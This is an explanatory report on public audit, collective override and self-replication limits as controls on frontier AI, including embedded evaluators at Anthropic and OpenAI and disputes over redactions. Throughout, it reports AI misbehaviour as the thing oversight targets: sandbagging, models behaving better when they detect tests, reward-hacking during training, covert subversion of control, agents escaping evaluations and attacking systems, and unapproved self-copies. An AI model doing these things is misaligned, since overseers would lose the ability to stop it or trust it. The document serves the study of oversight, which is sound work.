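# Public audit, collective override and limits on self-replication as controls on powerful AI systems

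## What are the three controls, and what are they meant to prevent?

Public audit, collective override and a limit on self-replication are three institutional controls on powerful AI systems. In a public audit, outside experts keep checking the company that built a system and publish results that anyone can use. A collective override gives a defined group of people the right to overrule or stop the system. A limit on self-replication bars the system from making working copies of itself without approval. All three work through people with defined rights and duties, in addition to anything the developer does inside the software to make it behave well.

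### Models, copies and agents

Current AI models get their behaviour from training rather than from hand-written instructions. Developers run examples through a network of simple processing units, and each time the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. After training, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance.

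Making the file is expensive, but copying it afterwards takes only a file transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the usual word for chips and computing time, whether for training a model or for running one.

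AI models are easier to copy and change than older dangerous machines. A second nuclear reactor takes years to build and inspectors can easily locate it, while running a second instance of a model takes only the file and some free chips. A company with many customers runs thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Developers also keep adjusting a model after release, through small rounds of further training and new connections to outside data, without repeating the full training run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, a problem aircraft inspectors rarely have.

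Some developers publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded such an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and users can run it where no one is monitoring. Brundage and colleagues design their audit scheme for models whose weights stay private, and say that only a subset of it applies to open ones. Override and replication limits face a similar restriction, because a group can stop only systems that someone is still responsible for. The controls are therefore best suited to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability and keep the weights private. Even for these companies, counting copies of the weights can understate how far a model's abilities have spread. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains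 much of the teacher's ability without receiving its weights.

A model alone turns an input into an output. A model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run code, becomes an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers have no effect until a reader acts on them, an agent can delete files before anyone checks its log, so how to stop it becomes an urgent question.

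### Three different threats

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system, is the threat that best explains why anyone would want all three controls. Published definitions vary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear one, even though California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both use the term. The EU code, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it lists self-replication among the possible sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, in which the system must be operating outside anyone's control and recovery must be extremely costly or impossible.

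*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the higher bar to reserve emergency response for catastrophes, and builds its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. For an override, this means a late stop order is still worth giving if recovery is possible, but if recovery is impossible, the outcome depends on what people did earlier. The EU's lower bar is more useful for audit, override and replication limits, since all three have to work long before a situation meets the higher one.

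People can also lose control of an AI system that doesn't resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful. If so much depends on a system that nobody would dare to press its stop button, passive loss of control is developing.

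In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties relevant to active loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured what it intended to, covered the whole property, and produced findings that would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. Their overall grade for the evidence was "weakly plausible", which is not a probability estimate and covers models available up to mid-2025. They add that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence might stay thin however large the danger is.

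Real incidents have since provided some of the evidence that laboratory tests could not. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) starts from agents that broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. The AI laboratories moved quickly to contain them, so these incidents do not appear to meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

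A system is aligned with its developer if it robustly pursues the objectives the developer intends. Such a system stays controllable, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. Audit, override and replication limits are safeguards of this kind. They are mostly useful when alignment has failed and nobody is sure of it yet.

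Misuse by people is a separate threat, in which the system does what its user asks and the user wants to do something harmful, such as break into a company's network or build a weapon. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of its council on the future of AI, distinguishes unacceptable uses, which people must avoid, from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid whatever its user asks. For example, an agent must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. A case can involve both, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. Running a stolen model is misuse because the thief still controls it, even though the developer can no longer stop it.

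The controls are also meant to prevent abuse of power by whoever runs the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that surveillance, prediction and persuasion by AI can expand the influence of the people who control it, even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. The paper does not treat concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself, and argues that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A collective override is one such means, but if the company's own managers hold every key, it does not protect the public from them, only from the machine. Giving the keys to outsiders helps, but it also gives those outsiders power over a system other people rely on.

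### What each control contributes

An audit supplies information about a developer by having an outside party check its claims and practices, using evidence that is not public. The audit's assurance level is how much confidence it supports, given what the auditor could see and what the auditor took on trust. The conclusions and assurance level must be published for the public to use the result, but the underlying evidence can stay confidential.

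Override lets people act on what a public audit finds. An override is a human decision that cancels an AI system's action, changes its instructions or stops it. An override consensus is a rule that the decision takes effect when a set number of members of a defined group, called keyholders, agree. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can act together. If the rule is three of five, the group can still stop the system when two keyholders are unreachable, and two corrupt keyholders cannot stop it on their own.

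The replication limit keeps down the number of AI systems that people must watch and be able to stop. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up another working copy of itself, including its weights, on other hardware without a person doing the work. The limit makes this a red line, a behaviour that the rules prohibit outright, unless someone with authority has approved the copy. The World Economic Forum lists self-replication among its candidate red lines because it undermines human control, particularly where systems evade shutdown. The Beijing statement of 2024, issued by scientists, takes up a similar idea.

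A "small" number of copies may still mean thousands, because a developer may have approved that many instances. The keyholders need a complete list of copies, which a ban on self-replication cannot guarantee because it covers only the copies that the system makes. An employee who steals the weights, for example, breaches the company's security without any self-replication. This is one reason the replication limit is not enough on its own, and Brundage and colleagues include the theft of weights in the scope of an audit.

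### Taking one away

Without an audit, the keyholders could use their override to stop the system but would have no good way of knowing when to. They would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, or wait for visible damage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It adds that the industry's safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Writing about the events of 2026, Verma similarly argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

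Without an override, an auditor can still record that an agent is doing something dangerous, publish a summary and send the full report to the company's board. Brundage and colleagues expect such findings to put real pressure on companies, because insurers, investors and government buyers would favour those that pass. That may well be true over a year, but if the agent does its damage in an afternoon, the audit can only record what went wrong.

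Removing the limit on self-replication undermines both public audit and collective override. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 instances, the keyholders vote to stop them, and all of them stop, but an unlisted copy is still running on rented hardware in another country. If that copy and its descendants could each make one more copy a day, there would be 1,024 of them after ten days. An audit could be accurate about every instance the auditor examined and still give the keyholders no information about the unlisted copy.

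A replication limit on its own is even weaker, because people outside the company are unlikely to learn of a breach without an audit, and nobody has the standing power to end it unless there is also an override.

### Separate origins

The three controls developed separately. Audit comes from finance and safety regulation. Private accounting firms have long examined companies' confidential books and published an opinion, while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly the same division of labour for AI. Outside safety checks have often been introduced only after a disaster. In the United States, approval of drugs before sale became mandatory after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders themselves pressed for the 1926 American law that introduced some certification.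 They thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

Collective override borrows from the shared control of dangerous equipment. In an American Minuteman missile crew, two operators must each confirm that a launch order is valid and then turn separate keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. This rule makes it hard to start a launch, but an override has to make it easy to stop a dangerous process, so requiring as many people to agree could make an override far too hard to use.

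The limit on self-replication resembles the rules for containing dangerous microbes. Laboratories keep these microbes behind physical barriers because a single escaped organism can multiply without any human help. Unlike a microbe, a large model can multiply only where there are chips powerful enough to run it, and people can count those chips.

### Rule, evidence and penalty

A ban on self-replication needs three things to work. The first is a rule that no copy may be made without approval. The second is evidence that a developer is keeping the rule, which might consist of records of where the weights have gone, inspections of data centres, or attestation, meaning a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. The third is a penalty for breaking the rule, such as a fine or the loss of a licence.

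The World Economic Forum sorts the available measures partly by timing. Registration, licensing and certification come before a system goes into use, and fines and liability come after a breach. The Forum doubts that consequences after the fact are enough for high-stakes systems. This doubt is reasonable because a penalty has to wait until someone detects the breach, by which time a self-replicating system has already made copies. The penalty also falls on a company or a person, since a model has no money of its own. The Forum counts automated shutdown as a means of enforcement too, but it is better treated separately from punishment because it ends the present harm, whereas a fine gives later developers a reason to be careful.

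The three controls differ in kind. The replication limit is a rule, audit produces evidence about compliance with that rule and about much else, and override is a way to intervene whether or not anyone has broken a rule. None of them is a penalty, so any punishment for a developer who hides a copy, misleads an auditor or ignores the keyholders has to come from a law or a contract.

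## What does an outside audit of an AI developer examine?

An auditor checks whether an AI developer's statements about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet some standard. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a particular statement, such as a figure for the compute used in a training run, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing something, such as how often a model deceives its users. Outsiders can do some of both with public information, but an audit also draws on confidential evidence.

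### From a claim to a report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of a Risk Report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (METR, 2026). In that section, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR also drew on non-public material, some provided by Anthropic for this review and some from an earlier one.

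The survey was weak evidence. METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. The argument also left out the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates the whole job.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence gathered since the model's release, including its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. But METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate, and wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. A simple pass or fail would not have shown that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its argument inadequate, which readers need to know when deciding how far to trust the company's next report.

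Developers normally get a chance to correct errors before an audit report comes out. Brundage and colleagues want this step to be structured and limited to facts, so that the company can't use it to soften the conclusions. In the Opus 4.6 case, METR expected Anthropic to revise the section and wrote a second review that took the changes into account. It published both reviews and recommended the original because it covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have seen the better argument but not the one it replaced.

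OpenAI wants time to repair problems before the public hears of them, as well as time to correct a draft, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Allowing time for repairs makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since repairs can't change what they did.

The published report should follow a standard structure. Brundage and colleagues want it to give the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

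All of this assumes the developer has made a claim definite enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that developers usually do. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

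Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to build audits around safety claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify. Apollo, a research organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has since begun to try this at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess there. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's control:

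- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These are much better claims to audit than "our model is safe", although they are not equally easy to settle. An auditor could refute the claim about internal use with a single transcript, but could not fully confirm it by searching. If they find no counterexample, they can report only that and how much of the record they searched.

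Auditors sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat such work, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

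### Kinds of access

With the simplest kind of access, the auditor gives the model tasks and records what it does. For cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI let some outside testers try early versions of its models both with and without safety measures. Testing without the measures shows what the model can do, while testing with them shows what an ordinary user could get from it. Testers have limited time, so even if they get nothing dangerous from the model, a more persistent person might. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

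Testers learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, before it answers. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill can be misleading if the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. OpenAI gave several organisations access to its models' chains of thought, and reports that they could identify cases of sandbagging that might not have been visible otherwise.

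An auditor with access to a model's internals can study the activity inside the network as it runs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what this activity represents. This is harder than reading a transcript, but in principle they could find a model processing the idea that it is in a test, even if its written reasoning never mentions one.

Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. They include checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and transcripts of what it did at each stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well, so a model that finds a way to cheat may be rewarded for it. An auditor who sees only the finished model might catch it cheating once, but an auditor with the training records could find out how often the developer's procedure had rewarded cheating and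 whether anyone had noticed.

Finally, the auditor can examine the organisation through governance records, figures on how the company divides its compute, and interviews with staff. Only this kind of access can establish whether the company uses the safeguards it has documented. Interviews are valuable because they can reveal documents the auditor wouldn't have known to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

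### The company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole organisation because it is easy to test one part and draw conclusions about the whole, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Suppose a model passes every test in its public version, while the developer's engineers use another version with fewer restrictions and no monitoring. The test results would be correct, but auditors would learn very little from them about the risk from the company. In their view, risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and governance, and a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

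This argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model might have worked inside the company for months and had chances to interfere with its successor's training.

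METR had already tried to examine internal use across the industry. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The report covered the risk from misaligned agents that the companies were using internally. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practices that a company would not have heard about from its competitors.

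Auditors also have reason to examine the organisation, because a company that wants to release a model next week may press its safety team to narrow the tests or approve the release early. Interviews and records of decisions might reveal that pressure, but tests of the model would not.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They accept that a single audit may cover only some of these, provided that other audits cover the rest.

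### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can publish the same conclusion based on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes the audit, not the company's safety. An AAL-4 audit could expose serious deception that an AAL-1 audit missed.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice. Most outside assessors then had only public information and public products. Developers that gave more access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, the scope and what was published. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, which it defines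 as systems no more than a year behind the best.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and assesses risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues want audits at this level soon for the developers closest to the frontier.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely on fewer assumptions and more direct checks than the lower levels. At AAL-4 the auditor should be able to rule out deception by the company on anything that matters. Honest mistakes are easier to find than deception, because the company hasn't arranged its records to hide them.

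An invented example may help. Say that a developer claims to monitor every instance of its newest model.

1. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring software and accept the company's list of instances.
2. For AAL-2, the auditor might interview engineers and compare the list with records of compute use.
3. At AAL-3, the auditor might take those records directly from the machines and not from a summary that staff had prepared.
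4. For AAL-4, the auditor would have to exclude the possibility that the developer was running more instances on hardware missing from every record.

The last step makes it fairly clear why Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To show that nothing is missing, an auditor needs evidence that the company could not have edited, and may also need to examine material too sensitive for any outsider to read. One option is to have an AI system analyse the material and report only the result, but such methods are new. Brundage and colleagues call for a research programme to make both levels workable at a reasonable cost, with trials of AAL-3 first. They also call for many more qualified auditors, since checking claims directly takes more time than accepting them.

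### Auditors inside the companies

By late 2026, a few auditors were working inside the companies they assessed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Reuters reports gives them until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

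Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

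METR was already at work when the announcement came. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

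OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Its own assessments, with no veto | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
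| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring planned | Findings under OpenAI's general terms | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, about released models only | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
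| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |

The outside audits at Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in scope. At Anthropic, METR can extend an inquiry about the model to the people who run it, while each assessor at OpenAI covers one part of the problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities there, but only within one training run.

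*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starting in early December. Transluce has privileged access to a handful of models, though it says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the public knows least about those models. In return, it may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes.

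Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omission affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter about interviews. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

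Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good choices and welcomes the work, which OpenAI allowed voluntarily, but agrees that it isn't what Altman pledged.

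The new terms are still an improvement on OpenAI's terms from a year earlier. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed written approval to publish anything, and all output from unreleased models was confidential. A right to redact is weaker than a right to approve, especially when the assessor can tell readers that a redaction mattered. But Transluce's restriction on internal-only models keeps some of the old rule.

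None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-4. METR's access at Anthropic extends to staff and practices across the company, which goes beyond the AAL-1 description and looks like an early attempt at AAL-2. The OpenAI assessments are harder to classify because they combine unusually deep access to a few things with none to the rest.

### Who pays, who chooses and who checks the auditor

In commercial audits, the company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors compensation that never depended on their results, and that some declined it. Such compensation can still influence an assessor who hopes for another contract.

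Several of the embedded assessors avoid this by charging no fee. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace. METR takes none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) adds that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Donations seem unlikely to cover thorough audits of every frontier developer. At Anthropic, METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question.

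The evaluator and the developer are less clearly separate in a much larger funding arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits if they believe AI is safe. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

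Goodfire shows that an outside auditor can be hard to distinguish from a contractor. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be excellent, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check in the way it might count Apollo's.

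The developers also choose who assesses them. OpenAI picked its four organisations and must approve the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because these people will see trade secrets. But a company that chooses its auditors could try several and keep the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

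An auditor's ties to a developer can be social as well as financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic published its terms a month after the essay appeared, and its promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism. The complaint that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has remains unanswered. Anthropic compares METR with resident bank examiners, but the comparison is limited because a bank can't remove its government examiners if it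 dislikes their findings.

Auditors also need oversight. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) provides it. Congress set up the board in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would have final approval over its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A company would then gain little from hiring a lenient auditor, because the auditor would risk losing the right to audit.

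In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues worry that separate, fixed standards will multiply and go out of date as AI changes. They propose a permanent board to keep revising audit methods. This would complement oversight of audits, since an overseer needs a current account of a good audit to identify a bad one. For now, the nearest equivalents are voluntary. For example, Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

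### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor who relies on interviews needs employees who feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says the three committed a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages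 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that letting companies police themselves is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and so is not neutral. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly right, since an employee might break a genuine confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

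Ordinary whistleblower protections may not cover employees who talk to an outside auditor. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. METR is a private nonprofit, so that right doesn't obviously cover conversations with it. Employees would need a separate written rule on what they may tell an auditor.

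OpenAI's November programme has a cautious version of such a rule. Apollo can speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, although it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. This protects employees from accidentally breaking a confidentiality rule, but it also means that someone outside the approved group who is worried about a manager's decision can't tell Apollo without the company finding out. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues is better for an audit, provided employees believe it will hold when the news is bad.

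## How can an audit be public and continuous without exposing secrets?

Publishing an audit lets outsiders check the auditor as well as the company. If METR released all its data, someone who distrusted METR could redo the calculations. But publishing some of what an auditor sees would do harm. Anyone with a model's weights could run it, and an exact description of a security hole helps attackers at least as much as it helps engineers. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* records that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The public has good reason to know that these vulnerabilities existed, but doesn't need instructions for exploiting them.

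### A different report for each reader

The usual compromise is tiered disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If some material is too sensitive for the whole audit team, a few members could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

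An auditor who holds secrets also becomes a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every extra reader of a full report adds some risk, which is a good reason to keep the top tier small.

So far, the company being audited has decided what the public version leaves out. How much readers can learn about those decisions has varied a lot between reviews. For its report on four developers in early 2026, METR let each company remove any non-public information about itself, and noted a removal only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. Some supporting details were removed without a note, so readers couldn't assume that nothing was missing where they saw no note.

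The terms of an October 2026 review were worse in one respect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change. But a veto is a problem even when it wasn't used on a published review, because readers can't count the reviews that never appeared.

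An auditor can also check the redactions, as METR (2025) did for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR compared the public text with what it had seen and found the removals accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The hardest test of tiered disclosure so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to the researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

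Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the increase.

The public evidence includes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. A reader who had only the public numbers could therefore reasonably believe that the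 rate of improvement had barely changed.

METR was more confident than that because of evidence it couldn't publish. It could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers did get an informal poll in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR considered this very loose evidence.

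Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable aim if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, because a public account of how one company sped it up would make the danger worse. But the same passages are worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether it made a particular cut for safety or for commercial reasons.

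The middle tier should have helped here, because a legislature or regulator could read the full report without handing it to competitors. On 27 November the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The refusal isn't absurd, because a committee can leak, but in this case it meant that only people Anthropic chose could see the evidence, and the committee had no more access than the public. Mowshowitz welcomes the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of it, but wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

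For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. That is awkward because critics such as Gyges already think METR is too close to Anthropic, and nobody can settle the argument by looking at the evidence.

Most people won't read even the redacted version. In the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that this applied only to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because AI is best at tasks with gradable answers.

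METR's access did produce one finding that no reader of public documents could have made. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less sure in the private version that the speed-up fell short of doubling. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

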